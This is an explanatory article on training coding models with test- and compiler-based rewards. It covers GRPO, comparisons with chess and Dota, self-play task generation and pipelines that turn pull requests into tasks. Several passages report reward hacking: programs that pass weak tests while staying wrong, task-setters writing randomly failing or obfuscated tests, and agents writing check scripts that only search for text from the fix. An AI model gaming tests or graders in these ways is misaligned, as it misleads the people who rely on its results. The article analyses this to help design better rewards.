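# Tests and compilers as rewards in reinforcement learning for programming, and what they miss

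## How a model learns to program from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by scoring its output with a computer program and making high-scoring output more likely. Developers use it mostly for mathematics, where the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and for code, where the program runs what the model wrote. To check code, RLVR relies on tools that programmers have long used on their own work.

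A unit test is a short piece of code that calls one part of a program with a known input and compares the result with the expected output. A test suite is a collection of these tests. A compiler translates source code into a form that a machine can execute. If the code breaks the rules of the language, the compiler stops with an error message, so it catches some mistakes before the program runs.

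A leap-year function should return true for leap years and false for other years. A very small test suite for it has two tests, which check that the function returns false for 2023 and true for 2024.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing what to write or do next. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout, and whatever turns the attempt into a score is the verifier. Training repeats four steps:

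1. The trainer picks a prompt, here a request for the leap-year function.
2. The policy writes several programs in reply. They differ because the policy draws each token (a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol) at random from a probability distribution.
3. The verifier runs each program against the tests. In the simplest scheme it returns 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some schemes grade the failures.
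4. An optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters, so that programs with high scores become more probable and programs with low scores less so.

A rollout can run much longer than it takes to write one function. In a repository task, built from a real code project, the model reads files, edits them and runs commands to fix an issue or add a feature. The Qwen team at Alibaba reported in its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) that the average rollout on such tasks grew from 50 to 130 turns during training. The main reward still came only at the end and depended on whether the task was complete.

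### From a score to an update

Most training of neural networks needs a smooth measure of error, one that shows which small change to the parameters would reduce it. A test suite gives no such slope. The method that gets around this is the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ r(y) · ∇ log p(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y a program, p(y | x) the probability that the policy writes y in reply to x, and r(y) the reward. J is the average reward, E means an average over programs the policy writes, and ∇ is the direction in which to change the parameters. The formula follows from writing J as the sum of p(y | x) · r(y) over all possible programs and using the identity ∇p = p · ∇ log p. Only p is differentiated and the reward is used as a plain number, so the verifier can be any program.

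Since log p(y | x) is a sum over the tokens of the program, a single score at the end affects the update for every token, including the harmless ones in a failed program. Averaging over many rollouts corrects this, but slowly. To reduce the noise, trainers subtract a baseline from the reward, which is an estimate of how well the policy usually does on that prompt. A baseline that does not depend on the sampled program leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all programs sum to one.

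Where the baseline should come from is a practical question. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, an early application of this method to code, used the score of the program that the policy writes when it always picks the most likely token. In their comparison of variants, the one without a baseline lost the most performance. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm for language models, trains a second network to predict the reward, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a cheaper option in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with each other. Each rollout receives an advantage:

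A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the group's rewards, and A replaces r in the policy gradient. Suppose the policy writes eight leap-year functions and two pass. The other six fail for different reasons, such as a reversed condition or a function that prints its answer instead of returning it. The two rewards of one and six rewards of zero have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each passing program therefore gets an A of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failing program gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The eight values sum to zero, so the total push toward the passing programs equals the total push away from the failing ones.

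| Programs passing, out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if passed | Advantage if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The method strongly reinforces a single success among failures and strongly discourages a single failure among successes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong. Some developers leave the division out. The training settings for *ExecCritic* (2026), a system in which agents write tests and repair code, subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. With these settings, two passes out of eight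 would give +0.75 for each pass and −0.25 for each failure.

The full GRPO objective also limits changes to the policy in two ways. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio in one round of updates, and a penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the policy.

### Groups that teach nothing

If all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes this constant in its account of GRPO. The trainer has generated and tested eight programs, but only the penalty for drifting affects the policy.

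A policy that never succeeds at a task therefore cannot learn it from pass/fail rewards. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much initial success is enough. They rewarded models only for producing one exact line from a film. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing the line made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. In groups of eight attempts, those chances would give at least one success in roughly 25% and 4% of groups. Because the models also differ in size, this comparison alone is weak evidence, but the researchers also raised and lowered the starting chance through prior training. Models that had seen the line learned it quickly, and models trained to avoid it failed. Reciting a line is very different from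 programming, but the chance that a group contains no successes is calculated the same way. Clay and colleagues also showed that rewards that give partial credit can overcome this problem.

Developers therefore choose training problems by how often the model solves them. Training only on problems that the model solves 20 to 80% of the time is common practice, according to *Reasoning & Inference-Time Scaling*, the publisher Manning's summary of a chapter by the researcher Nathan Lambert. At a 20% solve rate, all eight attempts in a group still fail about one time in six. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the Qwen team estimated a pass rate for every task and removed the tasks that were too easy, along with failures that looked like noise.

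### Checks in place of human preferences

RLVR reuses most of the machinery of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made chatbots helpful and polite. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the policy trains on that network's scores. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* contrasts the two methods using two prompts. A request to explain opportunity cost has no single correct answer, so the score must reflect learned preferences about clarity and completeness. A function that computes Fibonacci numbers can be checked with just a few assertions, for instance that the tenth number is 55.

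DeepSeek explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) why it preferred such checks to neural reward models. Its researchers had found that neural reward models invite reward hacking in large training runs, meaning that the policy obtains the reward by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. Retraining the reward model also takes computing power and complicates the process. They therefore used rules to score mathematics, code and logic, and checked competition programs with a compiler and predefined test cases. The last training stage of R1 still included a reward model for helpfulness, built from 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had ranked. The researchers used it only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against preference scores risked reward hacking.

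So training often uses both kinds of reward for the same model, depending on what a program can check. A program can easily check whether a function returns false for 2023, but whether a colleague could maintain that function is a matter of judgement.

### From CodeRL to current coding models

In 2022, Le and colleagues at Salesforce had already combined most of the parts of this method: a language model as the policy, a compiler and unit tests to supply the reward, and a baseline reward. Their model of 770 million parameters solved only 2.69% of the problems in APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming exercises, with one attempt per problem. GPT-J, nearly eight times as large, solved 1.82% after ordinary fine-tuning. Not all of that gain came from reinforcement learning, since the system also had better pretraining and repaired programs at test time.

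The name RLVR came two years later, with *Tülu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for training a model after its initial pretraining. It kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and none otherwise. (Under GRPO, a 1-point reward would give the same advantages, because the scale cancels.) According to Lambert, who worked on it, the team first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards", but dropped that name because a verifier does not need a single true answer to compare with. For example, one test suite can check many different correct leap-year functions. Tülu 3 applied RLVR to about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and exact instruction following, and left code execution to later work. The RLVR stage did not change the scores of the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models on HumanEval, a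 standard test of short programs.

DeepSeek-R1 showed in January 2025 what the method could do at scale. Its forerunner, R1-Zero, learned from rule-based rewards alone, with no human-written examples of reasoning to imitate. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts across all subjects. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published later in *Nature*, reports separate scores for the stages of R1. One round of reasoning-focused reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved from 57.5% to 63.5% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems, and from 39.6% to 44.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repository issues. Guo and colleagues list a reliable verifier as one of three things needed to bring out such abilities,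 along with hard questions and enough computing power.

By 2026, rewards from execution were the normal choice for coding models, at least among developers who publish their methods. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that execution was the primary reward for generating code, repairing programs and resolving repository issues. The Qwen team synthesised about 800,000 checkable software tasks for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The team's later paper on rewards for coding agents, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), describes tasks built from repositories as a major source of synthetic training data, citing Kimi, GLM-5 and Cursor. It also reports that pass/fail test results are widely regarded as the most reliable reward for these tasks. Smaller projects use execution rewards too. *CodeMidas* (2026), for example,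 combines GRPO with automatically written tests and uses no reward model.

### The check as a proxy

These rewards mainly measure whether a program works. *RLPF* (2026), which proposes rewarding speed as well, notes that training for code usually separates correct programs from incorrect ones and leaves efficiency to later evaluation. A program counts as correct if it passes the available tests.

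This is called a proxy objective, something measurable that training rewards in place of what people want. People want a leap-year function that is right for every year, but the reward tests only two. In the Gregorian calendar, century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so 1900 was not one. A program that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 gets 1900 wrong but passes both tests. In the group of eight above, it would receive +1.73, the same as a correct program, and training would make the model more likely to write it.

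Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert writes that most setups for mathematics and code do without a learned reward model because over-optimisation is not much of a problem there. The Qwen team disagrees, arguing that the gap between the proxy and the intent widens during training and that reward hacking is inevitable if an imperfect objective is optimised for long enough. "Inevitable" may be too strong for any particular run, since the policy gradient can only reinforce shortcuts that appear in a rollout. But the divisible-by-4 program could easily turn up, because it is shorter than the correct one and many people would write it first.

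## Why code is easy to score automatically, compared with chess and Dota

Before developers applied reinforcement learning to code, its best-known successes were in games such as chess and Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. The reward in these games is at least as easy to automate as the reward for code. Software can tell who won a game without human help or mistakes, whereas a test suite can only estimate whether a program does what someone wanted. Code's advantages are that a score usually arrives sooner and comes with more information about what went wrong, and that people have already written checks for a huge number of different tasks.

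### Conditions for an automatic reward

In *Verifiability* (November 2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that AI improves fastest at tasks it can practise. He says the practice environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score any attempt.

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (July 2025), had made a similar argument a few months earlier. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

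1. Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the score follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them so far. But he adds that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify tasks to compare with.

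In the table below, the first three rows apply Karpathy's conditions and the other five apply Jason Wei's.

| Condition | Chess | Dota 2 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resettable | Set up the board again | Start a new game | Restore a saved copy of the project |
| Efficient | Millions of games in hours | About 45 minutes of play per game | Seconds for one function, much longer for a repository task |
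| Rewardable | The rules decide | The game engine decides | Tests decide, once someone has written them |
| Objective truth | Yes | Yes | Yes for whether tests pass, often not for whether the program is good |
| Fast to verify | Instant, but only after a whole game | Instant, but only after a whole game | Seconds to minutes |
| Scalable to verify | Yes | Yes, with many machines | Yes |
| Low noise | Exact for the game, vague about each move | Exact for the game, very vague about each action | Depends on the tests |
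| Continuous reward | Win, draw or loss | Win or loss, plus points that developers add | Pass or fail, or the share of tests passed |

### Chess: one number at the end of the game

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess starting from random play, given only the rules. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), its reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with nothing for capturing a queen or controlling the centre.

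A single number at the end does not show which move lost the game. AlphaZero's network therefore makes two predictions for every position: a probability p for each move, and a value v, which is its estimate of the final result. Before each move in training, the program also ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, which gave it a second and usually better set of move probabilities, π. Training minimised this error:

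l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The (z − v)² term moves the estimate toward the actual result. If the network rated a position at 0.2 and went on to win, the term is 0.64, and training raises the estimate for similar positions. The π · log p term brings the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search, and the last term keeps the parameters θ small. Over many games, positions that often precede losses get low values without anyone labelling bad moves.

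AlphaZero learned through self-play, playing both sides with its latest parameters. This keeps the rewards varied, which training on code needs too. A beginner who only plays grandmasters always loses and gets a reward of −1, but a copy of the beginner is an even match and improves at the same rate. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) calls this a perfect curriculum, though *MAESTRO* (2023) explains that players can cycle through the same strategies when they forget how to beat their earlier versions.

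AlphaZero trained for nine hours on 44 million chess games, which were generated using 5,000 specialised Google chips. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72.

### Dota 2: twenty thousand steps and a list of points

In Dota 2, each team tries to destroy a building called the ancient in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019 after ten months of training. A game lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames per second, and the system acted on every fourth frame, so a game had about 20,000 steps, compared with about 80 moves in chess. The training machines ran the game at roughly half speed, so one game took about an hour and a half.

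It is hard to judge any single step in a Dota game from a win or loss after 20,000 steps. OpenAI therefore added smaller rewards and penalties for things that players generally consider good or bad, a technique called reward shaping. Winning was worth 5, and the death of a hero, the character a player controls, was worth −1. Each unit of gold gained was worth 0.006, so at the start of a game, gaining about 830 gold gave a hero as much reward as winning.

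OpenAI gave a last hit, the blow that kills a unit, a reward weight of −0.16, even though last hits are a basic way to earn gold. The gold and experience from a last hit already earned separate rewards of about 0.56 in total, and the negative weight reduced this to about 0.4. Killing an enemy hero had a weight of −0.6 for the same reason.

The developers also made several adjustments to these points:

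- They subtracted the average reward of the opposing team, so that one side's gain was always the other side's loss.
- They multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and collect far more points late in the game. After 45 minutes, gold counted for about a tenth of its original value.
- They gradually shifted from rewarding each hero for its own results to sharing rewards across the team.

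Team members chose the weights at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game, and changed them little afterwards. Berner and colleagues also tried a small-scale run that rewarded only the final result. The agent reached a skill rating of 155, well above the 100 of a hand-written bot, but learned much more slowly than with the full list of points. So the final result gave Dota a fully automatic reward from the beginning, and the hand-set points mainly made learning from it fast enough to be practical.

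### What code does better

Tests for a single function usually finish in a moment. Tests for a whole project take longer, but trainers can limit how long they run. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Yuxiang Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) told their model to choose tests that run in under 90 seconds. The model's attempt can take much longer than the check, particularly in rollouts of more than 100 turns. Masud and colleagues class checking as needing few resources when a model writes single functions and many when it resolves repository issues.

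Failures in code also come with an explanation. A compiler usually gives the line where it found an error, and a failing test typically shows the expected and actual results. If someone added a test for 1900 to the leap-year suite, the divisible-by-4 program would fail with a message that the expected result was false and the actual result was true. The policy gradient uses only the reward, but a policy that can read the message during a rollout can correct its program and try again. RLEF, one of the methods in Masud and colleagues' survey, trains models to improve their code over several turns in this way.

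Code can be scored without an opponent, which makes progress easier to measure. If the pass rate on a fixed set of tasks rises, the policy has got better at passing those tests. In self-play, the two sides stay evenly matched however strong they become, so Silver and colleagues had to run separate games between different players to track AlphaZero's strength.

Perhaps the biggest advantage of code is that so many tests already exist. Jason Wei describes tests as a way of doing verification in advance. Reading code to see whether it is correct is tedious, but good test cases make any new solution quick to check. Programmers had been writing tests for decades before anyone used them as rewards. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues list several collections built on real projects, including SWE-rebench, with more than 21,000 Python tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub, and SWE-smith, with 50,000 tasks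 from 128 projects. These tasks cover a wider range of skills than 44 million games of chess, which only train a model to play chess.

Games have an advantage over code at the start of training. When two players move at random, one of them will sometimes win, so AlphaZero could start from random play. Random characters almost never form a program that passes a test, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for code starts with a language model that can already program.

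### A separate check for every task

Winning is the goal of chess by definition, and the same rules scored every game AlphaZero played. In programming, each task needs its own check, and each check is only a proxy for the goal. Building these checks takes work, and the Qwen team argues that verification has become the harder part for coding agents.

Masud and colleagues draw the same contrast with games. A program can pass its tests and still be insecure, slow or hard to read, and improving one of these qualities can worsen another, so no single number measures them all. People also disagree about what to check in a program, whereas chess players agree on whether a position is checkmate. Alperen Keles, who writes about verification, doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for any system.

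OpenAI Five's points were also an approximation, but the developers could check them against wins and losses, which the game engine recorded automatically. If the point weights had encouraged the system to collect gold and neglect the enemy's base, it would have lost games. Programming has no such automatic final result, so when a program passes bad tests, someone has to notice the problem by other means.

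### Self-play without an opponent

Self-play gives a chess program an endless series of suitable opponents. The nearest equivalent for code is an endless series of tasks that the policy solves only some of the time. Since 2025, several groups have trained models to create such tasks themselves.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two. With the leap-year function, it might predict the output for 1900, find a year that returns true, or write the function from examples. If the solver succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer earns 1 − s, but it earns nothing when s is 0 or 1. Across mathematics and code, the trained model scored 1.8 points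 higher on average than earlier models trained on human-selected questions.

Short programs have limits as teaching material. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues point out that a person with only a Python interpreter could learn everything about Python, but not what real codebases contain. In their system, Self-play SWE-RL, the model works in real repositories. It plants a bug, weakens the tests that would catch it, and then, in a second role, tries to repair the code. The removed tests serve as the task description. The planting role receives:

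- −1 if the bug fails a series of automatic validity checks
- −0.8 if all attempts to repair it succeed or all fail
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

If one of eight attempts fixes a bug, the reward is 0.775, and if four do, it is 0.1. The formula favours very hard bugs, but eight attempts can't reliably distinguish a very hard bug from an impossible one, so the best target is a success rate of around 20%.

The model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks. It also stayed ahead of a version trained on the same projects with human-written issues and tests. A simpler reward that only checked whether the bug was valid worked nearly as well as the difficulty formula, perhaps because a success rate from eight attempts is noisy. The instructions for planting bugs mattered more. When the researchers only asked for bugs, the model made trivial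 one-line changes. It learned more when they told it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes.

Yuxiang Wei and colleagues also explain why this kind of self-play cannot run for as long as it does in chess. A chess player gains only what the opponent loses, so each has to find better moves, but a task-setter can earn its full reward without teaching anything. It could write a test that passes at random 20% of the time or, if the rules forbid this, hide the random failure in the program and make the code unreadable. It could also stick to one narrow skill, such as multiplying ever longer numbers, and adjust the length to keep the success rate right. The researchers recommend basing tasks on varied real code and stopping before the task-setter finds such strategies.

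Their argument is theoretical, but later work describes similar problems in practice. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied self-play on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof. They report that self-play stops improving in long runs, and argue that the task-setter learns to produce artificially complicated problems. To counter this, they had the model also judge whether each new problem was natural and relevant to the unsolved ones. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved more problems after 200 rounds than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each.

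In code repair, the planted bugs can become less like those people make, because unit tests don't check whether a bug is realistic. To prevent this, *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) rewards similarity to a small set of reference bugs and mixes those bugs into the training, which raised the average repair rate by 7 points over ordinary self-play. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives the task-setter a higher reward when a task would push the solver's parameters in the same direction as a fixed set of 32 solved mathematics problems would.

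The solver's own reward still has to come from running the code. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) compares seven training set-ups in which a solver predicts the output of Python functions. Training collapsed when the solver's reward came from an internal signal instead of the true output, and it collapsed even faster if the proposer had access to the true output.

Finding tasks of the right difficulty also remains hard. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 63 groups of four attempts at generated bugs. All four attempts failed in 47 groups and all four succeeded in 3, so about 79% of the groups gave no signal. A stronger teacher model fixed 17 of the 47 unsolved bugs at least once, so those were solvable. The researchers trained the weaker model on the teacher's repairs, then applied reinforcement learning to tasks it had begun to solve some of the time.

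The method started from 101 real issues and raised the weaker model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7%. The group's own version of Self-play SWE-RL reached 29.1%, or 29.9% with help from the teacher. Scores varied by about one percentage point between evaluation runs, so the method's lead is modest. The method also needs a better model as the teacher, which the developer of the strongest model doesn't have.

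### Whether checking is easier than writing

Jason Wei's law is useful because many tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to verify than to solve. He also lists exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it, and checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing the essay.

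*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that people believe checking a solution is easier than producing one because they consider a biased set of examples. They think of problems in NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and conclude that checking is easy. As a counterexample, anyone can write a program that halts (eventually stops), but no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

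This matters less if the person checking can reject a confusing program and ask for one that obviously halts. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike defends the principle that evaluation is easier than generation, using bugs as an example. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large codebase, but if a model points to a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real.

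However, confirming one bug is much easier than confirming that there are none. A test suite is quick because it tries just a few inputs. Even 400 tests covering a full cycle of the Gregorian calendar, from 2001 to 2400, would miss a bug that affects only the year 4000. So code is easy to check mostly because tests show only whether a program works on the inputs tried, while people care whether it works on all of them.

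### Go or StarCraft

All of this assumes that the software can run in isolation. In *AI for coding is still playing Go, not StarCraft*, Piotr Migdał argues that much ordinary programming is different. Migdał compares programming competitions to Go, a board game with short rules in which both players see the whole board, and everyday software engineering to StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which players manage hundreds of units on a partly hidden map. Engineers deal with outdated documentation, mismatched versions and failures whose causes they can't see. If a service stops responding, they have to work out from logs and other indirect evidence whether its server is overloaded or the cloud provider has an outage.

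Migdał's 2025 article is out of date in its view that AI tools are of limited use in large codebases, but its point about training environments has lasted better. A model would need at least several communicating services, a database and realistic traffic to practise handling outages.

OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a game with hidden information and very long matches, so these features alone don't rule out an automatic reward. The game's engine can start a new match at any time and determine the winner, but a company's live system has no such engine. Nobody can replay an outage a million times, and a service that responds again may still have the fault that brought it down.

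## How a test suite becomes a reward

To use a programming task in RLVR, developers need a description of the task, a safe place to run code and a set of tests that produces a score. Programming contests supply most of this. For repository tasks, developers have to assemble these pieces from the history of real projects, which is much more work.

### Contest problems

A contest problem asks for a program that reads some input and prints an answer. Each test pairs an input with the output that a correct program should print. Comparing the outputs as exact text isn't always enough, since some problems accept, for example, a set of numbers in any order. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,600 contest problems and found that about a quarter needed a special comparison function.

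Programming contests usually publish a few example tests and hide the rest. Training can use the same split, with public tests that the policy sees and hidden tests that decide the reward. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for it. A policy that saw every expected output could write a program that just prints those outputs, and a small public set is quicker to run while the policy is still working. In CodeContests, the collection used in the paper, the typical evaluation problem has only one public test.

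RLEF trains a policy to use the results of the public tests in a loop:

1. The policy reads the problem and writes a program.
2. The verifier runs the program on the public tests. If any fail, it adds the details to the conversation, such as the expected and actual outputs or the error message.
3. The policy tries again, with at most three attempts in total.
4. Once a program passes the public tests, or after the third attempt, the verifier runs the hidden tests as well.
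5. The reward is 1 if every test passes and −1 if any test fails. A response without valid code costs 0.2.

In one problem, the program receives two numbers, l and r, and must find the largest remainder from dividing one whole number in the range from l to r by another that is no larger. For 8 and 26 the answer is 12, because dividing 26 by 14 leaves 12. The trained model's first program printed 13. After seeing the mismatch, the model wrote a program that tried every divisor, which was too slow for ranges near a billion. After feedback that execution took too long, it wrote a third program that calculated the best divisor directly and passed all the tests.

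The table shows the share of CodeContests test problems that Llama 3.1 models solved with feedback and up to three attempts.

| Training | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 10.5% | 27.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 10.9% | 32.9% |
| RLEF | 16.0% | 40.1% |

Before this training, the models often submitted the same program again despite the error message. The smaller model's gain came entirely from learning to use feedback. When it wrote three independent programs without feedback, its score fell from 11.8% before training to 9.7% after. When Gehring and colleagues gave the trained models feedback from unrelated problems, the models repaired far fewer errors.

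### Turning a merged change into a task

Software developers usually propose changes through pull requests, which others review before merging them into the project. Many pull requests link to an issue that describes the problem, and many add tests along with the fix. A merged pull request can therefore provide a task description, a solution and a way to check other solutions.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, automated the conversion. They started with 33.3 million pull requests on GitHub from 2021 to 2025 and kept about a million after filtering. The pipeline then processes each one as follows:

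1. A language model splits the merged change into the fix and the tests.
2. The pipeline restores the project to its state before the fix and adds the new tests.
3. A building agent, which is a language model that can run commands, installs the software that the project needs. It also writes a script that runs the relevant tests and reports success or failure.
4. The pipeline runs the script on the old code, where it must fail, and on the fixed code, where it must pass. If either result is wrong, the agent revises its work, for up to 100 turns.

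The finished environment is saved as a container image, a copy of all the files and libraries needed to run the project in isolation. In training, the policy receives the issue and the old code, and the script's result is the reward.

Step 4 rules out two kinds of useless task. If the script passed on the old code, the policy could earn the reward by doing nothing. If it failed on the fixed code, perhaps because of a missing library, even the reference fix would earn no reward. Letting the agent revise its work raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94% on a held-out set.

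But a script can meet both conditions without running the project. Some agents wrote scripts that only searched the source files for text from the reference fix. Such a script rejects a correct fix that is worded differently and accepts broken code that contains the right text. Chen and colleagues had a model inspect each script during the build and reject these shortcuts. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5's scripts distinguished the old code from the fixed code in 85.0% of cases, but only 77.8% also passed the inspection.

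The pipeline produced 807,693 tasks from 52,960 projects. The Qwen team also uses the pipeline in *The Verification Horizon*, which describes two further precautions. A project's version history can contain the future fix, so the team deletes all history after the date of the pull request. It also turns off network access for tasks that don't need it.

Even a script that passes these checks may test behavior the issue doesn't describe. The Qwen team therefore used another agent to remove tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. Training on the remaining tasks gave better results on two of three benchmarks and similar results on the third. Tasks that the policy never solved were more likely to be faulty, so a task with a zero solve rate isn't necessarily hard.

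### Why old tests must still pass

Suppose a project contains a leap-year function that checks only whether a year is divisible by 4. Someone reports that it gets 1900 wrong, and a new test checks that it returns false for that year. A policy could pass this test by making the function return false for every century year, but the function would then be wrong for 2000, which the old code handled correctly. It could even pass by making the function return false for every year.

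The new test can't detect either mistake, but existing tests for 2000 and 2024 can. SWE-bench, the benchmark that established this way of building tasks, therefore keeps two lists of tests for each task. Tests on the first list must change from failing to passing. Those on the second, which programmers call regression tests, passed before the change and must still pass.

SWE-Universe applies its before-and-after condition to the whole script, so the script detects this kind of damage only if the building agent includes the relevant older tests.

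### All or nothing, or a share of the tests

Developers can give a program that passes k of n tests a fractional reward, r = k / n, instead of an all-or-nothing reward of 1 or 0. This gives the policy something to learn from before it can solve the whole task. But the number of tests passed can be a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct.

Suppose the leap-year suite has ten tests. Eight use years that are not leap years (1900, 2021, 2022, 2023, 2025, 2026, 2027 and 2100), and two use leap years (2000 and 2024). A stub (a placeholder with no real logic) that always returns false passes eight tests. Another program contains the full Gregorian rule but does not convert its input from text to a number. It crashes on its first calculation and passes no tests, although a programmer could fix it in seconds.

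Now suppose a group of eight rollouts contains one correct program, two stubs and five copies of the crashing program. GRPO, which compares rollouts within a group, gives them these advantages:

| Program | Tests passed | Advantage, all or nothing | Advantage, fractional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 of 10 | +2.65 | +1.59 |
| Stub | 8 of 10 | −0.38 | +1.12 |
| Crashes at the start | 0 of 10 | −0.38 | −0.77 |

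The fractional reward reinforces the stub and discourages the program that was nearly right. If the group instead had two stubs and six crashing programs, the stubs would get +1.73, the same as two correct programs would get under the all-or-nothing reward. Under the all-or-nothing reward, every program in that group would get zero and the policy would learn nothing. The program that checks only for divisibility by 4 also passes eight tests, so it gets the same fractional reward as the stub.

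The fraction of tests passed is even less informative for repository tasks with many regression tests. If one new test fails and 99 old ones pass, a policy that changes nothing scores 0.99. Developers could give partial credit only for the new tests, or give the new tests more weight, but they would have to decide how much to penalize breaking an old feature.

Gehring and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and He and colleagues all use all-or-nothing rewards. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues also use them in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but suggest credit for passing some of the tests as a possible remedy for sparse rewards. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues set the reward for their contest problems equal to the number of trusted tests that a program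 passes.

### Running code that nobody has read

During training, a policy writes huge numbers of programs that run before anyone looks at them. Some will delete files, fill the memory or never stop, so trainers run these programs in a disposable sandbox, usually a container. *SWE-Hub* (2026), a system for producing repository tasks, identifies each container image by a fingerprint of its contents, so every attempt starts from the same files. It also gives every task a standard test command, whatever language the project uses.

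The verifier needs a time limit because a program may never finish. Unless a problem sets its own limits, RLEF allows ten seconds and one gigabyte of memory per test. In contests the time limit is also part of the task, since a slow algorithm counts as wrong. In a study by He and colleagues, 30.0% of the incorrect programs from three language models failed by running out of time, compared with 14.9% of incorrect human programs. But a correct program that runs close to the limit may fail when the server is busy.

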